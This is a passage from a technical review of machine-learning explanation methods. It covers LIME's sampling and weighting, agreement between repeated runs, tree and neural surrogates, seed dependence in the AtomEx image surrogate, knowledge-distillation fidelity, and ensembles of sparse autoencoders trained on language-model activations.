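They trace this to the weights. Suppose an image has 20 patches and each perturbed copy loses each patch with probability 1/2. With σ = 0.25, a copy that lacks ten patches has a weight of e^−160, or about 10^−70, and a copy that lacks one has a weight of about 10^−7. The chance that a random copy lacks at most one patch is 21/2²⁰, or about 1 in 50,000, so a run of 2,000 perturbations will usually contain no such copy. The weighted data then have almost no influence compared with the ridge penalty, so the coefficients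 shrink towards zero and their order depends on the few copies that happened to be closest to the original image. With a penalty of 1, it would take roughly nine trillion perturbations for the evidence about any one patch to weigh as much as the penalty.

Tan and colleagues prove that LIME's coefficients come within ε of their limit, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of perturbations is of the order

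ε⁻² × d⁹ × 2^(8d) × e^(8/σ²) × log(4d/δ)

where d is the number of patches. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies this by e²⁴, about 26 billion. Their remedy, GLIME-BINOMIAL, puts the weights into the sampling. It removes each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/σ²)), so most copies are close to the original when σ is small, and then counts all copies equally. It has the same limit as LIME, but the corresponding number is

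ε⁻² × d⁵ × e^(4/σ²) × log(4d/δ)

Both expressions give a sufficient number of perturbations, but fewer may be enough. At σ = 0.25 the second still contains a factor of about 6 × 10²⁷, yet Tan and colleagues report stable explanations with 200 to 400 perturbations. They also tested GLIME-GAUSS, which adds random noise to the image instead of removing patches.

| σ | Chance of removing a patch (BINOMIAL) | BINOMIAL, 128 perturbations | BINOMIAL, 1,024 | GAUSS, 128 | GAUSS, 1,024 |
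|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 9 million | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.872 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.875 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.883 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.865 | 0.910 |

The near-perfect agreement in the first row is misleading. At σ = 0.25, GLIME-BINOMIAL removes patches so rarely that 1,024 copies of an image with 50 patches would almost certainly all be identical to the original. The regression then has no information about any patch, and the runs probably agree because the software breaks ties the same way each time. Once GLIME-BINOMIAL does remove patches, the index for 128 perturbations falls to 0.6 or lower. GLIME-GAUSS is stable at every width, but it describes how noise, rather than missing patches, affects the model's output.

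Random sampling is unnecessary when the neighbourhood is very small. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* gives empirical evidence that, as σ shrinks, LIME's coefficients approach the changes in output from removing one patch at a time. Computing those changes for 20 patches takes 21 queries, and the results are the same every time if the target model is deterministic.

Whether the weights collapse also depends on how LIME measures distance. Tan and colleagues used straight-line distance. Garreau and Mardaoui describe cosine distance as the default for images. Under their formula, with a width of 0.25, a copy missing half of its patches keeps a weight of about 0.5, and they treat the penalty as negligible in that setting.

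Some differences between explanations would remain however many perturbations were used. When Tan and colleagues replaced missing patches with black, white, red, blue, yellow or the patch's average colour, the explanations often disagreed on the most important patch (a Jaccard index below 0.7), even with more than 2,000 perturbations. Each colour defines a different neighbourhood, so averaging over colours would mix explanations of different neighbourhoods.

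### Reporting how far the rankings agree

An analyst can also show the differences between runs, which an average hides. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez, 2021) fits many LIME formulas on bootstrapped sets of perturbations and uses each one to rank the patches of an image. It then reports each patch's mean rank and a consensus score. A score near 1 means that the formulas agree on the patch's rank, 0.5 means that its ranks are spread evenly, and a score near 0 means that some formulas rank it near the top and others near the bottom.

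A mean rank can hide disagreement among the formulas. If half of them rank one of eight patches first and the other half rank it last, its mean rank is 4.5, the same as that of a patch that half rank fourth and half rank fifth. The consensus score distinguishes these two patches.

For the explanation as a whole, they report Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. With K formulas and M patches,

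W = 12 × S / (K² × (M³ − M))

where S is the sum of squared differences between each patch's total rank and the average total. If two formulas rank three patches 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2, the totals are 3, 7 and 8. S is then 14 and W is 0.78.

Schulz and colleagues tested the method on small photographs divided into eight patches. Increasing the number of perturbations per formula from 10 to 1,000 raised the consensus. Increasing the number of formulas over the same range made the estimates of agreement more precise but did not raise the consensus. This would be expected if extra formulas measure the variation and extra perturbations reduce it.

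The target model was an ensemble of five neural networks, and the full method also draws each output from a randomly chosen network. The disagreement it measures can therefore come from differences between the networks as well as from sampling variation. Testing whether LIME would repeat its explanation of one fixed model requires the version without the random choice of network.

### Replacing the straight line with a tree

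A small tree can capture a combination that a linear formula misses. A linear formula fits the model that needs two patches at once with a fidelity of only 0.67, but a tree with two splits reproduces it exactly. *Tilia* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) replaced LIME's linear formula with a regression tree and explained random forests on eight datasets. Averaged over the datasets' 21 classes, R² rose from 0.51 to 0.82.

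Part of that gain comes from the complexity of the trees. Li and colleagues used cross-validation to choose each tree's depth, from 2 to 10, and a tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves. They therefore present importance scores instead of the tree. These scores have no natural sign, so the method marks every variable as positive for the predicted class and negative for the others. As a result, the reader can't tell whether a higher income raised or lowered the prediction, which a linear coefficient would show.

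The trees reduced the difference between runs in 11 of 20 comparisons with LIME, mostly on datasets with many variables, but increased it slightly on average when S-LIME supplied the perturbations. Li and colleagues also combined 5, 10 or 15 runs by keeping the variables that ranked highly most often. On a set of book reviews, a single tree already had an R² above 0.99, and combining runs hardly changed it. In the same experiment, LIME's R² was 0.91 to 0.92 when the target model was a logistic regression, which is nearly linear, but only 0.49 to 0.61 when it was a decision tree.

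*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compares linear formulas, ordinary trees and neural decision trees, whose splits are gradual instead of abrupt. The target model is a neural network with four hidden layers. Stability is measured as the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means the coefficients always keep the same proportions.

| Dataset | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree | R², linear | R², tree | R², neural tree |
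|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Digits | 0.980 | 0.816 | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Wine | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

On California Housing, the linear explanations were almost identical from run to run but captured less than a third of the variation in the network's output. Trees are not always better, though, since the linear formula was the most faithful on Ames Housing and more faithful than the ordinary tree on Diabetes. This is probably because the network was close to linear there, and a tree needs many small steps to approximate a slope.

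Shrestha and colleagues describe their curved formulas as more faithful and more stable than LIME's linear ones. However, they measure stability by how little the error varies from one explained input to another, which does not show whether two runs on the same input would give the same explanation.

### Fidelity depends on where one measures it

All of these scores average over a neighbourhood, and most of a neighbourhood can be far from the input that the user asked about. In Burger's experiment with points near a network's decision boundary, the error close to the point was twice the overall figure. He also compares each surrogate with a forecast that always returns the target model's average probability:

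skill = 1 − (surrogate's squared error / constant forecast's squared error)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the target model, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than the constant.

| Distance from the explained point | Share of evaluation inputs | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.79 |
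| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.74 |

The surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average at the explained point. Burger fitted each surrogate, a two-variable logistic formula, on 3,000 perturbations, so sampling variation can explain little of this error. The formula mainly fits the distant inputs because there are so many of them, and it misses the sharper changes near the boundary.

The choice of perturbations can change an explanation far more than an ordinary rerun does. In Burger's census experiment, a fresh draw of real records changed the top variable in 8% of cases. Switching to LIME's own generator, which samples more widely and ignores relations between variables, changed it in 90% and raised the squared error on nearby real records from 0.0064 to 0.0172. Averaging runs of that generator would not bring the error back down, because every run would draw from the same unsuitable neighbourhood.

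### How much of LIME's error is random

The stability scores for neural networks give a rough estimate of how much error averaging could remove. Suppose that repeated runs give coefficient vectors of about equal length with an average cosine similarity c. Random variation then accounts for a fraction of about 1 − c of their squared length. If the variables have similar spreads and are uncorrelated across the perturbations, the random part of the squared error is about (1 − c) × R², as a share of the variance in the target model's output. For California Housing, this is 0.001 × 0.297, or about 0.0003, out of a total error of 0.703. Averaging infinitely many runs would raise R² from 0.297 to about 0.2973. For Digits, the least stable dataset, the random part is about 0.005 out of 0.757. The random part is no more than about 1.3% of the error on any of the eight datasets.

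Li and colleagues' results agree with this. LIME and S-LIME both had an average R² of 0.51, so S-LIME's larger samples brought essentially no improvement. The trees' average R² was 0.32 higher. In these experiments, nearly all of LIME's error comes from fitting a straight line, the choice of neighbourhood, or both.

Random error matters when there are few perturbations per variable. For an ordinary least-squares fit with d variables and n perturbations, it adds roughly d/(n − d − 1) times the error of the best linear formula. With 1,000 perturbations, that is 2% for 20 variables but 150% for the sepsis model's 600. Narrow neighbourhoods have a similar effect because they leave few perturbations with any weight. Tan and colleagues found that with σ = 0.25 or 0.5 and 2,048 perturbations, LIME's R² was close to zero, while GLIME's linear formulas did better. Much of LIME's error there came from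 the penalty, and averaging separate runs would not remove that error. Pooling the perturbations in one fit weakens the penalty, and sampling close to the input does so with far fewer queries.

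## A neural surrogate of an image classifier trained from three seeds

An analyst can average the coefficient of income across LIME runs because it means the same thing in each run. Some surrogates learn their own components as well as the weights, so two runs may divide the target model's evidence into different parts. A recent surrogate for image classifiers, trained from three random seeds, shows how much those parts can differ when fidelity is almost the same.

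### Groups of image regions and a scorecard

Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, explain one yes-or-no decision of an image classifier at a time, such as whether a photo shows a school bus. The target model is a vision transformer, a neural network that cuts an image into patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. Its weights stay fixed. The method has four steps:

1. Run the target model on 16 slightly shifted views of the image, which gives patch descriptions on a grid of 56 × 56 sites.
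2. Compare each description with 20 learned prototypes and assign the site to the group of the most similar one. Ten groups can count as evidence, and the other ten absorb regions that the explanation ignores.
3. Give the maps of the ten evidence groups, and nothing else, to a small neural network that predicts the target model's decision. Each group has a learned sign, so more of a positive group can never lower the score. The prototypes and this network learn together.
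4. Freeze the groups and replace the network with a scorecard. A positive group earns a whole number of points if it covers enough of the image, and the card accepts the image if the total is high enough.

One school-bus card has six groups, including wheels, window rows and yellow panels, and requires 5 points. A photo of a bus earned 14 points, and a photo of an ambulance earned 2, for its wheels. Tredowicz and colleagues named the groups by looking at them.

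### Nearly equal fidelity, different parts

The study trained this surrogate from seeds 101, 211 and 307 and tested each run on 4,158 images. The target model labelled 64 of them as beagles and 56 as school buses. Because these classes have few images, the study uses balanced fidelity, which averages the surrogate's agreement rate on images the target model assigns to the class and its agreement rate on all other images. Each missed beagle lowers balanced fidelity by 0.78 percentage points, and each missed school bus lowers it by 0.89. The table gives error counts for the network in step 3, inferred from the published rates.

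| Class | Seed | Balanced fidelity | Images missed | Images wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 101 | 99.39% | 0 | 50 |
| Beagle | 211 | 99.52% | 0 | 39 |
| Beagle | 307 | 98.82% | 1 | 33 |
| School bus | 101 | 99.83% | 0 | 14 |
| School bus | 211 | 99.65% | 0 | 29 |
| School bus | 307 | 97.19% | 3 | 11 |

Tredowicz and colleagues compared the explanation maps from every pair of seeds on the images that the target model accepts. To estimate the chance level, they compared one seed's map of an image with another seed's map of a different image of the same class.

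| Agreement between two seeds | Beagle | By chance | School bus | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the whole positive regions | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Share of jointly positive pixels in matched groups | 73% | 29% | 87% | 35% |

The first row is the Jaccard index, applied to areas instead of lists of variables. The second row leaves out every pixel that is positive for only one seed, which is where the seeds disagree most. Multiplying the two rows gives a rough estimate that includes those pixels. By that estimate, about 40% of the combined positive region is in matched groups for beagles, and 65% for school buses.

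Similar fidelity was a poor guide to whether two runs would produce the same parts. On school buses, all three seeds produced nearly the same parts (roof, window rows, lower body and wheels), even though seed 307 had clearly lower fidelity. On beagles, seeds 101 and 211 differed in fidelity by only 0.13 points and marked much the same region, but they divided it differently, and seed 101 had a group for the muzzle that seed 211 lacked. Seed 307 had a positive group of its own that also picked up specks of grass.

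A reader who sees only one seed can also get too good an impression. On beagle images, the three seeds placed an average of 95.0% of the positive area inside hand-drawn boxes around the dog. Seed 101, which supplied the published pictures, placed 99.4% there, so the other two must have averaged about 93%. Tredowicz and colleagues point out that the pictures show a favourable seed. The seeds differed more on the class "vault", whose photos show ceilings and arcades. The evidence groups covered 63.5% of the image in seed 101 but 35% and 23% in the other two.

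The study does not compare the scorecards of different seeds. However, the beagle card from seed 101 includes the muzzle group, so seed 211 cannot produce the same card:

| Group on the seed-101 beagle card | Points |
|---|---|
| Top of the head | 5 |
| Paws and legs | 2 |
| Muzzle and face | 2 |
| Ears | 2 |
| Neck and back | 2 |
| Needed to accept | 6 |

This card also suggests how different parts can give almost the same decisions. The muzzle's 2 points change the decision only if the other groups total 4 or 5. Images that the target model classifies as beagles score a median of 6 points more than required, so most would pass without the muzzle.

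High fidelity is also easy to reach on this test. A linear classifier with no groups, applied to the average of all the patch descriptions, scored 98.5% for beagles and 99.4% for school buses.

### Matching groups before averaging

Group 3 in one run may not correspond to group 3 in another. Swapping two prototypes, such as 3 and 7, along with their weights doesn't change the function the surrogate computes, so training doesn't favor any of the 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten groups. Averaging the third prototype across runs could therefore mix wheels with windows and produce a prototype that fits neither.

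The analyst therefore has to match the groups first. Tredowicz and colleagues did this only for comparison, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the most shared pixels. Researchers who compare the dictionary features of sparse autoencoders face the same problem.

Suppose two runs each divide a dog into three positive groups, and 100 pixels are positive in both runs. The table counts the pixels that each pair of groups shares.

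| | Run B, group 1 (back) | Run B, group 2 (upper head) | Run B, group 3 (muzzle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, group 1 (face) | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| Run A, group 2 (ears) | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| Run A, group 3 (back) | 18 | 0 | 2 |

Pairing the groups by number puts 4 + 24 + 2 = 30 pixels in matched groups. If we take the largest overlap first, face pairs with upper head (30) and back with back (18), but this leaves ears with muzzle (0), for a total of 48. The best pairing is face with muzzle (20), ears with upper head (24) and back with back (18), for a total of 62.

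Even the best pairing joins groups with different meanings. The face group covers 54 of the 100 pixels and the muzzle group 22, and they share 20, so their Jaccard index is 20/56, or 0.36. In the AtomEx comparison, the pairs that counted as counterparts had indices from 0.33 to 0.85, so those at the lower end may be no more alike than this face and muzzle.

Some groups have no partner. In each pair of AtomEx runs, up to two positive groups had an index below 0.15 with every group in the other run. Runs can also differ in how many groups they use for one kind of evidence. When Tredowicz and colleagues explained a classifier of heart ultrasound videos, one seed divided the coloured blood-flow signal among four groups and the other two seeds used three. The analyst then has to drop the extra group or keep it at reduced weight, as with a variable that only one LIME run selects.

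The analyst could then average the matched prototypes. But each site would now belong to the nearest averaged prototype, so the groups would change size and the old area thresholds would no longer fit. The analyst would have to refit the scorecard to the target model's decisions. This would produce one readable card, but it might not match the target model better than the original three.

Averaging or voting on the outputs avoids matching, but the reader has to follow all three cards. Each beagle card has five groups, so three cards have 15, drawn from three different sets of parts. Even one card is hard to use. In an online study, 30 people studied a scorecard and six solved examples for each of three classes, then predicted the target model's answers for 24 new photos. They were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 87.5% for applying the cards perfectly.

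### How much fidelity a vote could add

If three surrogates each match the target model on 99% of inputs, a vote among them can raise fidelity by at most one percentage point and at worst lowers it to 98.5%.

Tredowicz and colleagues averaged the seeds' scores in their tables but never combined the seeds themselves, so each surrogate and card comes from a single run. Their error counts still put limits on the errors a majority vote of the three networks would have made. The vote would have missed no images, because only seed 307 missed any. It would have wrongly accepted an image only if at least two seeds did, which could have happened on at most 61 images for beagles and 25 for school buses.

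| | Beagle | School bus |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three seeds | 99.24% | 98.89% |
| Best seed | 99.52% | 99.83% |
| Majority vote, lowest possible | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Majority vote, highest possible | 100% | 100% |

The vote could therefore beat the best seed by at most 0.48 points for beagles and 0.17 for school buses. The likely gain is smaller because the seeds probably make many of the same mistakes. On average, 34 of the 41 images that a beagle surrogate wrongly accepted showed other dog breeds. If the more lenient seeds also accept every image that a stricter seed wrongly accepts, the vote scores the same as the best seed for both classes.

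Fidelity has more room to improve on difficult images, but a vote could also reduce it there. Tredowicz and colleagues also tested the surrogates on the five classes that the target model places closest to each class. Of the images that the target model rejects, the beagle surrogates rejected only 33.5% on average, and the school-bus surrogates 71.3%. If the seeds erred independently and every image were equally hard, a majority vote of three would lower the beagle figure to about 26% and raise the school-bus figure to about 80%.

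The surrogates also share an error that voting is unlikely to fix. Replacing the pixels of one positive group with pixels from another image changed the target model's decision in 84 of 1,040 beagle tests, but the surrogates' decisions changed in only 2.4% of those 84. Their scores usually moved in the same direction as the target model's, but other evidence was enough to keep their decisions positive.

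Ensembling neural networks helps much more when the individual networks are weaker. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) reports that averaging ten networks that differ only in training randomness easily improves accuracy by 5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. In *FLMNet* (2026), a study of predicting clicks on adverts, the gain from pooling K seeds grew in proportion to 1 − 1/K, as the formula for the error of an average implies. At that rate, three seeds give two thirds of the gain that unlimited seeds would give. Both results are about predicting true outcomes.

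### Why neural students fail to match their teachers

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Most students are too complicated to serve as explanations, but they show what limits a neural surrogate's fidelity when it doesn't have to be readable.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues gave the student the same architecture as its teacher, so that it could in principle copy the teacher exactly. With a small network for handwritten digits, the student's predictions matched the teacher's on over 99% of test images once the student had enough training examples. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, they matched on fewer than 80%, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the training data.

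More data raised the student's agreement with its teacher only slightly. For a teacher made of five networks, simple crops and flips gave 84.5% agreement, and the best of many ways to vary the training images gave 86%. The student did not fully match its teacher even on the images it had trained on, where agreement was 95% with the synthetic images and only 60% with the heaviest distortions.

Stanton and colleagues traced the problem to optimisation, the search for good weights. In a smaller network, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%. They then started students at a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still ended in a poor solution with up to 25% of the teacher's weights, but agreement reached nearly 100% with 37.5%. A matching solution therefore existed, but ordinary training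 did not find it from a random start. Neither a larger query sample nor an average of several students would remove all of this error.

Their figures are not comparable with AtomEx's 99%, because their students chose among 100 classes from raw pixels, while AtomEx makes one yes-or-no decision from patch descriptions the target model has already computed. But one of their controls applies to any surrogate, since two models can agree on many inputs simply because both are right. They compared each student with a second student trained on a different teacher, and the second often agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as the first student did.

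Later work confirms that students copy their teachers imperfectly but disagrees about how much this matters for accuracy. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) argues that some systematic departures from the teacher are desirable. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also never found perfect agreement between student and teacher, but it found that students that followed their teachers more closely gained more from distillation, especially with small datasets. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation between fidelity and performance.

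A faithful surrogate also has to copy the teacher's mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distilled students were not always more like their teachers than control students were. When they were, agreement often rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that researchers should report what a student fails to preserve instead of relying on its overall score.

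Distillation can still bring students much closer to their teachers. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) examined networks that identify which particle produced a spray of debris in a collider. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, distillation reduced the gap between the two networks' predicted probabilities, by more than half on average. Two students with different architectures made almost the same predictions after learning from the same teacher, so averaging them would change little.

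## Eight sparse autoencoders joined into one dictionary

AtomEx uses at most ten groups of evidence, and runs with different random seeds already find different groups. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns tens of thousands of parts, and two runs may share fewer than half of them. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) proposed keeping the parts from all the runs. Their ensembles of eight SAEs reconstruct a language model's activations more accurately than one SAE does, but the dictionary is eight times as long.

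### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

When a language model reads a token (a word or part of a word), each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation. In Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. An SAE approximates the activation a by a sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

â = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₘfₘ + b

The vectors f₁ to fₘ are the *features* and b is a constant vector. An encoder computes each coefficient from the activation:

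cᵢ = h(wᵢ · a + eᵢ)

Here wᵢ and eᵢ are learned weights, and the function h sets most coefficients to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between a and â, usually with a penalty on the nonzero coefficients. TopK SAEs need no penalty because they keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, so a reader can describe an activation as, say, "legal text" plus "French" plus "end of a sentence".

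An SAE imitates the activations at one place inside the model, not the model's predictions, so researchers usually report its fidelity as explained variance, the R² from the background section averaged over the entries of the activation vector. High explained variance does not guarantee a useful explanation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time and still give no insight.

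### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and the same data, in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They paired the features of two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by the encoder weights wᵢ and once by the directions fᵢ. A feature counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

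Two runs that each trained a dictionary of 131,000 features on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. With dictionaries of about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M, two runs shared 42%. The shared fraction hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose matched each feature to its nearest neighbour instead of requiring one-to-one pairs, so the strict pairing does not explain the low figures.

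The overlap depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. SAEs that penalise the sum of the coefficients shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with this penalty on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common. Longer training also raised the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered it.

Training more SAEs continues to yield new features. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight, and the trend suggests that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs were trained. Many of these features are meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. On average, though, features found in more runs were easier to interpret.

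### Averaging reconstructions joins the dictionaries

Gadgil and colleagues call their simpler method *naive bagging*. It trains M SAEs from different initial weights on the same data and averages their reconstructions. Ordinary bagging also resamples the data, but storing resamples of such large datasets is impractical, and training every SAE on the same data isolates the effect of the initial weights.

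Gadgil and colleagues prove that averaging the reconstructions is the same as joining the dictionaries. Each reconstruction is a sum of features plus a constant vector, so their average is

â = (1/M) × (sum of cᵢfᵢ over all features of all M SAEs) + average of the M constant vectors

This has the form of a single SAE's reconstruction, with M times as many features and every coefficient divided by M.

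Suppose the activation is (4, 2). The first SAE has the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) and rebuilds the activation as 4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (4, 1). The second uses one feature, (0.8, 0.6), and gets 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). Their average is exactly right:

2 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) + 2.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 2)

Averaging removed the error, but the reader now has three active features instead of one or two. Features from different runs rarely point in exactly the same direction, so they can't be combined the way the coefficients of linear formulas can. Averaging SAEs of the same size therefore usually produces a larger SAE.

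In *boosting*, the first SAE learns to rebuild the activation, and each later SAE learns to rebuild what the earlier ones left over. The ensemble adds up their outputs. In the example, a second SAE would learn to supply the missing (0, 1). Boosting also joins the dictionaries, but without dividing the coefficients by M. Its later features describe what earlier SAEs missed, so a reader may need the earlier features to understand them.

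Bagging can remove only the variance that comes from the initial weights, whereas boosting can also reduce bias. Gadgil and colleagues prove a bound on this bias, but they assume that the ensemble fits its training activations well and does nearly as well on new ones, which weakens the bound as evidence that boosting reduces bias.

### Eight small SAEs against one large one

Gadgil and colleagues used the language models GELU-1L (which has one layer), Pythia-160M and Gemma 2-2B. Each SAE had about 16,000 features and was trained on 800 million tokens. They tuned the base SAE to explain about 90% of the variance, then built ensembles of eight with the same settings and repeated the experiment five times. The first version of their paper compared the ensembles only with the base SAE. The ICML 2026 version adds a comparison with a large SAE that has about 130,000 features, as many as all eight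 together.

| Explained variance | Base SAE | Large SAE | Eight bagged | Eight boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.875 | above 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.906 | above 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |

Both kinds of ensemble beat the base SAE on every model. Bagging beats the large SAE only on Gemma 2-2B.

Bagging gains much more on Gemma partly because variance between SAEs makes up more of the base SAE's error there. Averaging eight SAEs with independent initial weights removes seven eighths of this variance, so dividing the drop in mean squared error by 7/8 gives its size. It is about 18% of the base SAE's error on GELU-1L, 29% on Pythia-160M and 77% on Gemma. Even an unlimited number of bagged SAEs would reach an explained variance of only about 0.90, 0.93 and 0.98 on the three models, respectively, which is below what eight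 boosted SAEs achieve.

On Gemma, bagging also won while using more active features per token than the large SAE. The bagged ensemble has almost three times as many as the boosted one. Gadgil and colleagues trained the large SAE to match the boosted ensemble, because even a very small sparsity penalty did not yield as many active features as bagging uses. Bagging reconstructs worse than the large SAE on Pythia-160M, where the comparison is fairer. The ensembles there combine TopK SAEs with 128 active features each, so both use about 1,000 per token, and the large SAE had the same target.

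On Gemma, boosting leaves 0.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 5.2% for a large SAE with the same number of features and the same sparsity target. But training takes about 125 hours on one GPU, compared with 60 for the large SAE, 89 for bagging and 11 for the base SAE. Boosting also has to train its eight SAEs one after another, while bagging can train them in parallel on eight GPUs.

However, better reconstruction may not mean better features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Matching-pursuit SAEs improved their reconstructions by exploiting noise, without learning the true features. Boosted ensembles might do the same, since both methods repeatedly fit the remaining reconstruction error, but the experiment did not include them.

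### More active features than numbers to explain

The number of active features matters more to a reader than the size of the dictionary, because the active ones make up the explanation of a given token. The first version of the paper reports the share of features that are active, which gives these approximate counts:

| Per token | Entries in the activation | Active, base SAE | Active, eight bagged | Active, eight boosted |
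|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 512 | 380 | 3,000 | 800 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 128 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 2,304 | 950 | 7,600 | 2,700 |

Bagging multiplies the number of active features by eight, since each SAE contributes its own. Karvonen and colleagues report that SAEs usually have 20 to 200 active features, so two of the three base SAEs were already well above that range before bagging.

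Every ensemble in the table also uses more active features than the activation has entries. Any 2,304 independent directions can rebuild a vector of 2,304 numbers exactly, without training. An SAE is useful because it needs far fewer than that for each token, and the ensembles have lost this advantage. If each feature on Gemma had a ten-word description, explaining a single token would take about 76,000 words with the bagged ensemble and about 9,500 with the base SAE.

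Many of the bagged features are near-duplicates. Gadgil and colleagues counted the features whose cosine similarity with every other feature in the dictionary was at most 0.7. Only 39% to 46% of features met this criterion in the bagged ensembles, compared with 91% to more than 99% in the boosted ensembles. Boosting produces fewer near-duplicates because a later SAE gains little by learning a feature whose contribution earlier SAEs have already removed from the remainder.

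This count somewhat understates the variety in a bagged dictionary. If all eight SAEs find the same feature, none of the eight copies passes, although a reader would want to keep one. Merging the copies would shorten the dictionary but leave the features found in only one run.

### Effects on the language model's predictions

Gadgil and colleagues did test whether the reconstructions preserve the language model's predictions, though only indirectly. The test puts the reconstruction back into the model and measures the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the true next token a high probability. The score is

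(loss with the reconstruction − loss with zeros) / (original loss − loss with zeros)

"Loss with zeros" means the loss after replacing the whole activation with zeros. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the average loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means it is no better than using zeros.

| Score for preserving the loss | Base SAE | Large SAE | Eight bagged | Eight boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
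| Pythia-70M | 0.982 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.978 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These differences matter more than they seem to, because replacing an activation with zeros raises the loss so much. If the original loss is 2.5 and zeros raise that loss to 12.5, a score of 0.978 corresponds to a loss of 2.72, while the bagged ensemble's unrounded score on Gemma, 0.9997, corresponds to 2.503.

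The ensembles did better than the large SAE on all three models, which is the best evidence that they are more faithful. Explained variance is an incomplete measure, as two of the results show. On Gemma, the large SAE explained more variance than the base SAE but preserved the loss no better. On Pythia-160M, bagging reconstructed the activations worse than the large SAE but preserved the loss slightly better.

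Still, the score compares losses on the true next token, so it is closer to accuracy than to fidelity. A reconstruction could make some predictions better and others worse and leave the average loss unchanged. This is unlikely to matter much when the reconstruction explains 99.5% of the variance, but could matter at 90%. A direct test of fidelity would compare the predictions, for example by counting how often the most likely next token stays the same.

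### Automated interpretability scores

One might expect the features in an ensemble to be harder to interpret. Gadgil and colleagues reply with automated interpretability scores, which did not fall by more than the margin of error. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, developed the method behind these scores:

1. Collect short passages of text that activate a feature.
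2. Show some of them to a language model, which writes a description of the feature.
3. Give the description to a language model along with new passages, and ask which ones activate the feature.

The score is the share of correct answers. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Interpretability score | Base SAE | Eight bagged | Eight boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.690 (±0.128) | 0.738 (±0.147) | 0.863 (±0.005) |
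| Pythia-160M | 0.840 (±0.003) | 0.857 (±0.004) | 0.852 (±0.018) |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.803 (±0.006) | 0.799 (±0.008) | 0.814 (±0.002) |

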